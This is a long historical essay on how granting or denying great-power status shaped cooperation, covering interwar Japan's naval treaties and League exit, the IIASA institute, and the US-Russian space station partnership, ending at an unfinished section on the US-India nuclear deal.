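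In November 1899 Chamberlain, a leading British minister, proposed a new triple alliance between the "Teutonic race" and the two branches of the Anglo-Saxon race, meaning Germany, Britain and the United States. He appealed to kinship with Germany in much the same language he had used for the Americans, but Bülow answered coolly and went on to push for the second navy law. Britain also reached agreements without any claim of common descent, allying itself with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Kinship made agreement with the Americans warmer, but it was evidently not a condition of agreement.

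Murray argues that American demands became negotiable while German battleships never did. Yet Britain tried more than once to negotiate about the battleships, and Tirpitz blocked it. She could reply that a power uncertain of its rank will cling to whatever proves it. Britain's demand that Germany first acknowledge British superiority can only have made that worse. Britain would have done better to drop the demand and to keep Churchill from publicly calling the German fleet a luxury while Haldane was in Berlin.

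It is doubtful that more respectful treatment would have achieved much with Germany. The Kaiser took Britain's willingness to talk in 1912 as proof that the German fleet had frightened it, and as late as 1914 Tirpitz was crediting his navy law with the improvement in relations. Leaders who believe that fear produced a concession have a reason to keep up the threat. The promise Bethmann Hollweg wanted most would also have left Germany free to defeat France without British interference, and Britain would have had to refuse it even if it had publicly recognized Germany as an equal. The Americans, by contrast, wanted Britain to defer to them in a hemisphere it was already leaving.

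## Japan between the world wars: a seat at the table and an unequal ratio

Japan, Britain's ally since 1902, was another rising naval power. It defeated Russia in 1905, took over German possessions in China and the northern Pacific in 1914, and came to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 as one of five great powers. Over the next decade Britain and the United States gave it some of the highest formal ranks a state could hold, but several times they also put in writing that Japan, or the Japanese, ranked below them. Japanese governments tolerated this treatment until the early 1930s, but by the start of 1937 Japan was no longer a member of the League of Nations or bound by the naval treaties.

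### A permanent seat and a refused sentence

The League's Council was its small executive body, with permanent seats for the great powers. The United States never joined, so Japan was one of only four permanent members, along with Britain, France and Italy. 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations and Japan* (2021) lists Japanese officials in senior posts, including Nitobe Inazō, an under-secretary-general, and Adachi Mineichirō, who presided over the Permanent Court of International Justice for three years. But the League dealt mostly with Europe, and the Japanese press sometimes called it a "European club".

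In February 1919, while the powers were drafting the Covenant, the League's founding document, Japan tried and failed to add a statement of racial equality to an article on religious freedom. Its delegates, Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, then spent weeks seeking support from the British dominions, which restricted Asian immigration. *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (Shimazu, 1995) shows that the wording narrowed during this time from the equality of races to the equality of nations. The last version asked only that the preamble endorse "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". The other dominion leaders had accepted a similar text, but William Morris Hughes, the Australian prime minister, refused and threatened not to sign the Covenant, and Britain backed him.

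The drafting commission took up the amendment on 11 April. Seventeen of its nineteen members could vote, and eleven voted in favour: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. Nobody counted the votes against. President Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the amendment had failed because the commission's decisions had to be unanimous. Makino and the French questioned this, since the commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by majority vote. Wilson replied that this amendment had met strong opposition. He meant opposition from Britain, so his ruling let the United States defeat the proposal without openly opposing it.

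According to Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate, argued that permanent representation on the Council would already give Japan complete equality with the other great powers. This was true of Japan's formal rank, but it did not address the treatment of Japanese people abroad, which the amendment also covered.

Shimazu argues that Japan wanted to secure its own place among the Western great powers, ease its immigration disputes and protect Prime Minister Hara Takashi, whose support for the League had many critics at home. In her account, it did not originally intend to demand equality for all races. She notes that the Japanese delegates worried almost entirely about British and American approval and made little use of French and Italian support. They had reason to feel insecure, because in late March the leaders of the United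 States, Britain, France and Italy had begun meeting as a Council of Four, without Japan. Japanese officers in Paris reported home that this proved Japan was not really a great power.

Some delegates suspected that the racial equality proposal was a bargaining chip for Shantung, the Chinese province where Japan had seized Germany's rights. Shimazu rejects this because Britain, France, Italy and Russia had already promised in 1917 to support Japan's claim. Still, the proposal's rejection probably helped Japan in the final bargaining. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, reported that Makino had hinted that a second rebuff, over Shantung, would make the situation very serious. On 30 April the Council of Four decided the Shantung question in favour of Japan and against China. Hara had already decided that racial equality was not a big enough problem to leave the League over.

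### Sixty per cent

After the war Japan, Britain and the United States faced a battleship race that would strain all their budgets. At the Washington Conference, which opened in November 1921, they agreed with France and Italy to limit capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (FCDO, 1924). The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3.

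Japan's naval experts had insisted on a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, explains that they expected an attacker to need a fleet at least 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only about 43 per cent larger than Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be about 67 per cent larger, enough to attack.

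| Japan's share of the American total | Japanese tonnage | American advantage over Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 315,000 | 67 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 367,500 | 43 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 525,000 | none |

By that rule Japan was safe at 70 per cent and exposed at 60. But the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed, and in return Japan got Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The Americans could not turn Guam or the Philippines into a major fleet base, and the British could not strengthen Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt, but both were more than 3,000 miles from Tokyo. An American fleet would have had to cross the ocean and fight near Japan without a well-defended harbour close by. That helped Japan a good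 deal more than another one and a half battleships would have.

The treaty also limited the American fleet. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, said in December 1921 that Japan was having the greatest difficulty paying for its own programme and could not cope with further American expansion. He added that only the United States could lend Japan money. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that he saw mutual cuts would make the American fleet less of a threat. Without the treaty, Japan's fleet would probably have ended up well below 60 per cent of the American one.

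The Americans disliked Japan's alliance with Britain, and the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 replaced it with a promise by Britain, Japan, France and the United States to consult one another in a Pacific crisis. Japan lost a two-decade alliance with the world's leading naval power, and the promise to consult was a poor substitute.

The minister, Kato, had to overrule Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, a naval adviser on his own delegation, who called the American proposal "outrageous" and thought it would deprive the navy of supremacy in East Asia. The minister conceded that his subordinate was right on naval defence alone, but held that Japan's security also depended on its international position and on cooperation with Britain and the United States. The delegation's reports praised the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, for respecting Japan's position, and spoke of "American efforts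 not to hurt our feelings or honor". These men saw the Washington conference as a recognition of Japan and a welcome change from the one in Paris.

### A number anyone could read

Japan's gains from the bargain were hard to see. Newspapers had little reason to report that no fort was being built on Guam, and few of their readers could judge how much strength a fleet loses in crossing the Pacific, but everyone could see that three was less than five. Britain had withdrawn its ships from American waters quietly, whereas Japan's lower rank was written into a published treaty and applied for as long as the treaty did.

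The two admirals also interpreted the ratio differently. Kato Tomosaburo saw it as placing Japan third in the world, alongside Britain and the United States and far ahead of France and Italy. Kato Kanji held that a sovereign state had a right to equal arms, so even 70 per cent was a concession. One and a half more battleships would have given the planners the strength they had calculated Japan needed, but would not have resolved his objection. Only parity could do that, and it would have given Japan command of the western Pacific, because Britain and the United States had other oceans to guard.

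The navy's quarrel soon reached the public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, describes a debate after 1922 in which well-connected journalists spoke for the "treaty faction" and the "fleet faction". Kato Tomosaburo, the treaty's most powerful defender, became prime minister in 1922 and died in office the next year. By then, a revised defence policy of February 1923 had dropped the principle of avoiding war with the United States, citing economic conflict and anti-Japanese agitation in California.

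### The Immigration Act of 1924

Since 1908 Japan and the United States had managed Japanese immigration through the informal Gentlemen's Agreement. Japan limited emigration itself, and in return the United States did not bar the Japanese by law, the way it had barred the Chinese. The agreement saved face for Japan by letting it present the restriction as its own decision.

The Immigration Act of 1924 ended it by giving European countries quotas and shutting out all "aliens ineligible for citizenship", a group that included the Japanese because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1922 that they could not be naturalised. A quota on the European formula would have let in fewer than two hundred Japanese a year, so the ban kept out few people. Its main effect was to classify the Japanese by race and group them with other Asians, and protests broke out across Japan.

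Scholars disagree about how much the act changed Japanese policy. *Ascending Order* argues that rising powers judge an international order by its openness and fairness, and that the act betrayed the sacrifices Japan had made for that order. It says the act persuaded many moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal, and strengthened the treaty's opponents. Oh replies that the evidence for this comes mostly from journalists, scholars, the public and a member of parliament, and that the government's conduct hardly changed. Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister that year, thought further protest would inflame opinion in both countries and achieve nothing. In 1927 Japan joined talks in Geneva on limiting smaller warships, which failed mainly because the British and Americans disagreed. A navy committee reported in 1928 that most officers still thought the Washington system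 had benefited Japan.

Oh has the stronger argument about policy, at least up to 1930. He attributes the calm to a distinction Japan's leaders drew between race and civilisation. They wanted other states to rank Japan with the West and above China and Korea, and a racial insult hurt them without putting that ambition out of reach. But a grievance can last without affecting policy immediately. Kato Kanji blamed the act on Japan's timid diplomacy, and he could raise that complaint again whenever the treaty came up for renewal.

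### London and the attack on Hamaguchi

In 1930 the naval powers met in London to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under the first article of the treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, except for some that France and Italy were still entitled to build. Matsudaira Tsuneo, one of Japan's delegates, and the American senator David Reed worked out a compromise that gave Japan about 69 per cent of the American total in the smaller classes, almost the figure its navy had wanted since 1921. But in heavy cruisers, which the navy valued most, Japan would still have only about 60 per cent.

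The public liked the treaty at first. Newspapers treated the navy's complaints as special pleading, and on 19 June a crowd at Tokyo Station greeted the returning delegates with shouts of "Banzai". The fleet faction fought back through speeches and patriotic societies, and argued that Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had infringed the emperor's constitutional right of supreme command by overruling the naval staff. On 14 November a young ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at the same station, and he died of the wound the following August.

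Nationalists hated Hamaguchi for his economic policy as well as for the treaty. His government had cut spending and returned the yen to the gold standard in January 1930, just as the world economy was collapsing. Prices fell steeply, and farmers who depended on silk exports lost much of their income. So the same cabinet stood for naval limits, friendship with the West and an economic policy that was ruining people.

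### Manchuria, Geneva and the end of the limits

In September 1931 Japanese army units guarding the South Manchurian Railway began to conquer Manchuria, in north-east China, without the cabinet's approval. Japanese newspapers and the public cheered. Violence at home silenced many who might have objected. In early 1932 members of an ultranationalist society murdered Inoue Junnosuke, who had been Hamaguchi's finance minister, and on 15 May naval officers and army cadets killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. The courts gave the officers light sentences, and much of the public considered them heroes.

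China took its case to the League. In February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1 that the Japanese army, not the local people, had created the state of Manchukuo in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against and announced in March that it would leave. *Japan and the League*, a newspaper article from that April, quotes a government spokesman's claim that the League had "trampled on Japan's honour and prestige". It adds that the public believed this so firmly that conciliation would have endangered the government. But the League imposed no sanctions, and Japan kept working with the League's health, labour and opium bodies for several years.

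Navy minister Osumi Mineo forced out the senior officers who supported the treaties. Japan now demanded a "common upper limit" for all three large navies. In theory the powers could have agreed on equal limits in public while Japan promised to build less. Matsudaira, by then ambassador in London, ruled this out in October 1934, saying the Japanese people would see any such promise as "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". In December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference.

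Ambassador Matsudaira told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the ratio really came from resentment of the Immigration Act. President Franklin Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen", and Matsudaira's own record partly supports that view. He had negotiated an unequal ratio in 1930, six years after the act. In 1934 he also proposed that the United States and Japan recognise each other's place in the eastern and western Pacific, which suggests that his government wanted a sphere of influence as well as respect.

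### Did denied status bring down the moderates?

Steven Ward, a political scientist, makes the fullest case for status as an explanation in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017). He distinguishes mild discontent, in which a state wants more territory, ships or rank within the existing order, from radical discontent, in which it also attacks the order's rules and institutions, at a risk that may exceed any likely gain. Ward traces the radical kind to "status immobility", a state's belief that established powers will never grant it the rank it deserves, whatever it does.

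This belief affects policy through domestic politics. Moderate leaders justify cooperation by saying that it will bring acceptance. If foreigners keep refusing acceptance for a reason the country cannot change, such as race, hardliners become more convincing than moderates. Leaders may then change their minds, adopt hardline policies to stay in office, or lose power to the hardliners. In Ward's account, Japan left the League after events that seemed to confirm that race would limit the status it could reach.

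Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019) debated the book with Ward in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*. Bajpai objected that Japan and the other powers in the book also wanted territory, military strength and economic rights, and that these aims might explain their behaviour just as well. He noted that Ward admits he cannot say how much weight to give status. Ward answered that a purely material account does not easily explain why a rising state would risk disaster to overturn an order in which it was doing well. He also pointed out that Japan had been building an empire since the 1890s, long before it despaired of acceptance, so he does not claim that blocked status explains Japanese expansion in general.

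That concession matters because the decisive step was an act of expansion. The army invaded Manchuria to protect and enlarge Japan's position there as Chinese nationalism spread and Soviet military power grew. Even if the racial equality clause had passed in 1919 and the naval ratio had been 5:5:5, Chinese nationalists would still have threatened Japan's railway, and the officers stationed along it could still have acted without asking Tokyo. Ward himself treats the Depression and the invasion as mostly independent of status.

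His account is more convincing about Japan's next step, leaving the League. Leaving brought Japan no territory, and a government interested only in Manchuria could have kept its seat and ignored the vote. Even here, Oh offers a more practical reason. Japan's leaders firmly decided to leave only in February 1933, when the army was preparing to invade another Chinese province, Rehe, and they expected sanctions and almost certain expulsion. They may have left to avoid being expelled. Leaving first would also have saved face, but it came after the army's decision to invade and did not cause it.

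### A decade of compliance

The years from 1922 to 1930 are good evidence that recognition can help a state accept less than it asked for. Kato Tomosaburo and his successors accepted an inferior ratio and said openly that they did so for Japan's international position. Japan's chief delegates to the Geneva talks of 1927 told the navy's hardliners that Japan should continue "to be ranked among the nations supporting peace". Public insults in 1919 and 1924 did not turn these men against restraint, which had brought Japan a Council seat and a place among the three leading naval powers.

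Money could also explain why Japan accepted the limits in these years. According to figures that Oh cites, arms fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930, while total spending hardly changed, so Japan was spending about two-fifths less on arms. Japan had been through a stock-market panic, an earthquake and several banking crises, and it needed American loans. It had ample reason to accept the limits even if it cared nothing for rank. Oh believes Japan had both motives. His evidence for the status motive is mostly what officials said in defence of the policy, and officials who wanted to save money would also have found it useful to talk about the nation's standing.

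The decade fits Ward's argument poorly but does not refute it. If each insult had strengthened the hardliners substantially, they should have gained control of policy soon after 1924. They gained it after 1930, when Japan had just won its best ratio yet and had suffered no new insult on the same scale. The Depression fits that timing much better. Status denial could still have shaped what came after, because people who had lost faith in their leaders for economic reasons wanted an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the fleet faction had been offering one for ten years. The treaties had also brought Western recognition mainly to the diplomats and admirals who negotiated them, so voters and young officers who turned against those men rejected the treaties too.

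## Joint science with Moscow: the IIASA institute and the International Space Station

The Americans and Soviets who planned a joint research institute in the late 1960s took great care that its rules, unlike those of the 1920s naval treaties, did not imply a ranking of countries. A quarter of a century later, by contrast, the United States brought post-Soviet Russia into a space station programme that NASA led and mostly paid for.

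### An institute with two leaders

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that American and Soviet scientists work together on problems common to all industrial societies, such as energy, health and the oceans. He asked McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, to pursue the idea. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the premier, Alexei Kosygin. Bundy could not assume that Moscow would join, since it had stayed out of Intelsat, the American-led satellite organisation.

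In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German delegations pulled out of the first planning meeting for IIASA, in Sussex, because of a crisis over Berlin. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist who worked on the negotiations and became IIASA's first director, recalled in a 1992 talk that the others considered going ahead but decided that no one would take the institute seriously without the Soviets.

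Twelve founding members signed the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in London in October 1972. IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists members from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan, four West European countries and four East European ones. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to compare policies for complicated systems, such as a country's energy supply.

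These members were scientific organisations. Gvishiani wanted East Germany to take part, but the United States did not recognise it, so the founders made the institute nongovernmental. This let East and West German scientists sit on the same council without either government having to acknowledge the other. The American member was the National Academy of Sciences, which passed on money from the National Science Foundation, a government agency.

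Bundy, Gvishiani and a few others agreed on the top posts during a walk in the woods near Moscow in June 1969. An American would run the institute as director, and a Soviet chairman would head its governing council, so each side could tell its own public that it held the leading position. Gvishiani made a sizeable concession by suggesting English as the only working language. He then chaired the council until 1987, according to SourceWatch's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis*.

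The dues are the best evidence that the Soviet government cared about rank. The United States offered 2 million dollars a year and did not expect the Soviets to match it, but they did, and in convertible currency, which they were short of. Each superpower was to pay a third of the budget, and six other members were to split the remaining third at about 333,000 dollars each. When the membership grew to twelve, each newcomer paid the same as those six. By that formula, the budget came to about 7.3 million dollars, and each superpower paid 27 per cent of it.

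The Soviet government had already secured the chairmanship, so if it had wanted only Western know-how, it could have paid less. The simpler explanation is that it wanted equal rank, though it may have expected the extra money to buy influence over the research. East Germany likewise insisted on paying as much as West Germany, and Bulgaria ended up paying the same dues as Japan. Not every member found the dues easy to pay. Tibor Vasko, who signed for Czechoslovakia, told IIASA that the charter needed an annex on payments in local currencies.

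### A name nobody could object to

The Sussex meeting had called the project the International Center for the Study of Problems Common to Advanced Industrialized Societies. The Soviets, who had not been there, asked what "advanced industrialized society" and then "common problems" meant. East Europeans liked "cybernetics", and others preferred "management science" or "policy analysis", but somebody objected to each. Raiffa proposed "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant.

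The word "advanced" caused trouble again in the charter. The Soviets wanted it removed, and the State Department threatened to delay American funding if it was. The negotiators took six months to settle on "modern societies" and another three to convince the French foreign ministry, which was checking the text, that the phrase could stay. Raiffa thought the issue trivial, but both governments evidently disagreed, since calling the members advanced would have implied something about who counted as advanced.

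IIASA ended up in neutral Austria partly by accident, though the location looks like the most deliberate signal of equality. The negotiators first chose Britain, but it ruled itself out in 1971 by expelling more than a hundred Soviet officials. France then offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, where historic-building rules forbade even a blackboard. Austria offered a run-down palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. France said it could exempt the institute from tax only through a treaty, and the United States would not sign one with East Germany. France proposed that Poland and Italy sign the treaty on everyone's behalf, and offered West Germany better terms in a trade deal to overcome its objections. The council still chose Austria, in what Raiffa remembered as its only real vote.

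IIASA's charter provided for majority voting but effectively gave the Soviet Union a veto on key issues. The founders spent years working out these rules, but the council never used them because it kept talking until everyone could agree on the wording.

Equality slowed the work. Western members wanted the institute to choose its own scientists, while Moscow wanted to control who went. After another six months they agreed that the Soviets would submit long lists for the institute to pick from, and would extend the lists if nobody was suitable. At first every cheque Raiffa wrote needed the signature of his Soviet deputy in Moscow, so a payment of 50 dollars could take three weeks. The institute also avoided sensitive subjects. Its council turned down a summer programme on the law of the sea as too political. The institute left out population because Gvishiani said that Soviet doctrine treated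 it as a capitalist problem, though Soviet reviewers complained three years later that the subject was missing.

### What it produced, and why the Americans left

IIASA's largest early project was a study of the world's energy supply over the following fifty years, published in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. It brought together well over a hundred scientists from both blocs. In 1984 Bill Keepin, who had worked at the institute, and the sociologist Brian Wynne showed that its scenarios mostly reproduced the modellers' input assumptions. The institute did better with acid rain. Its researchers built a model that traced sulphur from each European country's chimneys to the forests and lakes where it fell, and governments from both halves of Europe used it to negotiate national limits in a 1994 treaty. The governments could accept its results partly because no single country owned the model.

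By then the American government had left the institute and come back. Raiffa thought the founders had made a terrible error in expecting Washington to contribute more once the experiment worked, because the people who created the institute lost power and their successors had no stake in it. The Reagan administration cut off funding to save money, and some officials also feared that the institute gave the Soviet bloc access to Western computers and cover for spies. The National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the membership with mostly private funds, and federal support resumed around the end of the Cold War.

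Because the institute was nongovernmental, one academy could easily replace another, but leaving had also been easy, since there was no treaty to renounce. The Soviet Union stayed and kept paying. Equal treatment had helped bring Moscow in and keep it there, but it gave the Reagan administration no reason to stay, because the United States did not need the institute to prove its rank.

### The bargain of 1993

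By early 1993 the American and Russian space station programmes were both in trouble. NASA had been planning Space Station Freedom with Japan, Canada and nine European countries since 1988, but its costs kept rising, and in June the House of Representatives approved its budget by only 216 votes to 215. Russia had a working station, Mir, but little money to replace it. In March the head of the Russian Space Agency, Yuri Koptev, and the head of Energia, the company that built Russia's crewed spacecraft, had written to NASA that merging the two programmes could save billions of dollars.

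President Clinton's staff wanted something dramatic to offer Boris Yeltsin at the two presidents' first summit, in Vancouver that April, and took up the idea. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) lists the administration's wider reasons. It wanted to employ Russian engineers who might otherwise work on foreign missiles, encourage Russia to obey missile export rules, build ties with Russia's aerospace elite and send hard currency to a friendly government. It also wanted to help Russia keep "one of the emblems of its great power status", so status was an explicit American purpose from the start.

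A Russian sale to India stood in the way. The trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to supply India's space agency with two rocket engines that burn extremely cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make more. Washington considered this a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles and their parts, and sanctioned both organisations in 1992. Russia had not joined the regime and argued that such specialised engines were hard to turn into weapons.

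The two governments settled the matter in stages:

1. At Vancouver, Yeltsin reportedly offered to cancel the Indian contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans reportedly answered that a role in the station and access to the commercial launch market were enough.
2. In June the Clinton administration made clear that nothing else could move until Russia gave way, and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin postponed a visit to Washington. The United States then threatened sanctions that would have shut Russia out of the launch market, which it could do because most communications satellites contained American technology.
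3. On 15 July, the day those sanctions were due to start, Russia agreed to follow the missile rules. It would still deliver the engines to India, but not the technology for making them.
4. The next day NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station.
5. On 2 September Chernomyrdin and Vice President Al Gore signed agreements on missile exports, commercial launches and a joint programme of human space flight. NASA would pay Russia 400 million dollars.
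6. In December the existing partners formally invited Russia to join them, and Russia accepted.

*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprints the agreements. They describe the $400 million as compensation for services, with $100 million due in fiscal year 1994 and the rest through 1997. Most of it paid for work on Mir, where American astronauts would spend a total of two years and the space shuttle would dock up to ten times. NASA needed the practice because Russia had far more experience with long stays in orbit. The American Institute of Physics put NASA's total purchases from Russia at almost $650 million.

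The Independent also valued the Indian order at 400 million dollars. If that is right, Yeltsin got roughly the compensation he had asked for, with Russia receiving it as a supplier paid for its expertise. A Russian spokesman could tell reporters that the Indian question had been "resolved optimally" (quoted in Pitts, 1993, *U.S. and Russia to Sign Agreements on Space and Energy*). India, which had no part in these talks, lost the technology and did not successfully fly a comparable engine of its own until 2014.

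Money and sanctions explain Russia's concession better than status does. Russia gave way on the day the sanctions were due, and its officials bargained hard over price. Days after the final signing in June 1994, The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia* quoted Koptev as saying he would have liked four times more. Recognition probably made the terms easier to defend in Moscow, where Yeltsin's opponents were accusing him of presiding over national decline.

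### Who built it, who paid and who took the credit

The first module is called Zarya, Russian for "dawn". A Moscow company built it, the United States paid for it and owns it, and a Russian rocket launched it. The early modules alternated between the two countries:

| Module | Builder | Who paid | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarya, early power and propulsion | Russia | United States | November 1998, Russian rocket |
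| Unity, a connecting node | United States | United States | December 1998, American shuttle |
| Zvezda, living quarters | Russia | Russia | July 2000, Russian rocket |
| Destiny, a laboratory | United States | United States | February 2001, American shuttle |

The station's first resident crew arrived in November 2000 in a Russian Soyuz spacecraft. Its commander was an American, William Shepherd, and the other two members were Russian. Anatoly Solovyov, a veteran cosmonaut, had reportedly given up a place on that crew because he would not serve under an American with much less experience. Command later passed back and forth between the two countries, and occasionally to their partners.

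The credit was believable because Russia had earned it. Zvezda came from the design for Mir's successor, and without Zvezda the station could not have housed a crew that early. NASA also gave up some of the shuttle's carrying capacity by moving the station's planned orbit to one Russian rockets could reach, though its advisers also wanted the change for safety, since it gave crews a second way up and down.

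Russia's formal authority was more modest, enough to protect its own part of the station but not to direct the programme. Under the interim agreement of 1994, the Russian Space Agency sat "on an equal basis" with the other members of the board that controlled the station's design, but NASA chaired the board. Russia could appeal against the chairman's decisions to a committee that the two agencies led jointly, and it did not have to apply a disputed decision to its own modules until that committee ruled. Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser, who helped devise the invitation to Russia, called the result a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

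The United States also gained. NASA said that Russian participation would save it $2 billion, though *Space Station* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the extra investments required would offset much of the savings. The gain in Congress was larger. A year after surviving by one vote, the station won in the House by more than a hundred.

### What recognition changed in Russia

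In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar held a workshop at George Washington University to assess the results of the station partnership. NASA funded the workshop but left the editors independent. One of the ten experts, Rose Gottemoeller, had helped develop the partnership policy in the White House. Most of the experts believed that the partnership had made Russian space companies more careful about missile exports. Russia's space agency had set up an export control department, and hardly any major Russian contractor on the station had been publicly accused of serious violations, while Russia's nuclear industry kept selling to Iran.

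This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the companies that won Western contracts also had the most to lose from a scandal. One participant doubted that the programme mattered much for missile proliferation, since it employed only a small part of Russia's rocket industry. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's station payments to Russia because it was worried about Russian help for Iranian missiles. It relaxed the law in 2005 because by then NASA needed to buy seats on Soyuz.

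The experts disagreed most about status. Some thought an equal place on the station was valuable to Vladimir Putin's new government and gave the United States some leverage. Another argued that Washington had made "a lot of noise about Russia being a great power" and then acted in ways that exposed Russia's weakness, which only humiliated it further. NATO had taken in three former Soviet allies in March 1999 and begun bombing Yugoslavia the same month, over Russian protests. The sceptic's case is strong, because a module with a Russian name could not make up for decisions that concerned Russia's security and its say in Europe.

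### China and Tiangong

China never got a similar invitation. In April 2011 Congress added a clause by Representative Frank Wolf to NASA's funding law. It bars the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Wolf cited espionage, the military's role in China's space programme and human rights. Congress has kept renewing the restriction, though later versions allow a project if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it will not leak sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. In 2013 NASA staff went further than the law required and turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets. Several prominent astronomers announced a boycott before NASA reversed the decision.

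China planned its own station, Tiangong, well before the 2011 law, although commentators sometimes say that this exclusion drove China to build it. In September 1992, more than a year before Russia accepted its invitation, China's leaders approved a programme with three stages: a crewed spacecraft, a small orbiting laboratory and a permanent station. China's Shenzhou spacecraft first flew in 1999, and a participant in Logsdon and Millar's workshop described it as clearly an upgrade of Soyuz. Beijing approved construction of the station in 2010. It launched a test laboratory in September 2011, five months after Wolf's clause became law, so the laboratory must have been nearly finished by the time the clause passed. The station's core followed in 2021, and its two laboratories in 2022.

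But China's exclusion began before the law. A Chinese minister said in 2007 that his country wanted to join the International Space Station, but it never did. An invitation then might have led Beijing to build its own station later, or to build a smaller one. It probably would not have stopped China from building one, since China had wanted an independent capability from the beginning, and even Russia, a partner for three decades, is now planning its own new station.

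China's exclusion more clearly affected who gets the credit. China now runs a station that it can open to others, much as it has founded its own international organisations. In 2019 China and the United Nations chose experiments from 17 countries to fly there, and in 2025 China agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan. If it had joined the American-led station late, it would have had modules and crew places but would not have been the host.

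Comparing Russia with China does not isolate the effect of recognition, because the United States had less to gain from a partnership with China and more technology to lose. Russia was short of money in 1993 and knew things NASA needed to learn, whereas China in 2011 had money and had flown only three crewed missions.

### Still in orbit in 2026

The station partnership has survived several crises. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, Russia's Soyuz spacecraft carried every crew for more than two years, and from 2011 to 2020 NASA had no other way to send astronauts up. Cooperation continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after it invaded all of Ukraine in 2022. The partnership lasted largely because neither country could easily run the station alone. Russian modules and cargo ships did most of the work to keep it at the proper altitude, and the American side supplied much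 of the electricity. In 2022 Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, but it stayed.

This cooperation did not stop the wider relationship from deteriorating. One expert at the 2000 workshop had correctly warned that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal".

Russia remains a full partner in the International Space Station. In July 2026 Russia and the United States agreed to operate the station through 2030 instead of 2028, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), which also reported strain between their space agencies over air leaks. In October the Russian Pyotr Dubrov took over command from the American Jessica Meir (Sputnik, *Russian Cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov Assumes Command of International Space Station*, 2026).

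The two agencies have also extended their agreement to carry each other's crew members. Roscosmos, as the Russian agency is now called, said it had done so at the Americans' request, which Петрова (2026) reported in the headline, *Роскосмос продлил перекрестные полеты на МКС до 2030 года по просьбе США*. A NASA spokesman, quoted in Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026), gave a technical reason, saying the swaps ensure that the station always has people trained to maintain it and make spacewalks.

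Russia is discussing with its partners whether to keep the International Space Station running until 2032, but it still intends to start launching its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). Cooperation has not spread to newer projects. Plans for Russia to join Artemis, NASA's programme to return to the Moon, have collapsed, as ABC News' *US-Russian crew arrives at the International Space Station for 8-month mission* (2026) noted, and Roscosmos is working with China on a lunar mission instead.

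## India's nuclear agreement with the United States, 2005–2008

When India lost Russian rocket-engine technology in the bargain of 1993, it had already been under a wider embargo for nearly two decades. The United States, and later most other suppliers, refused to sell it nuclear fuel and reactors because it had tested a nuclear device and would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 the United States offered to end the embargo and let India keep its weapons, and India agreed to open most of its power reactors to international inspectors. India thus accepted part of a system it had denounced since the 1960s, though it has never signed the treaty.

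### Two classes of state

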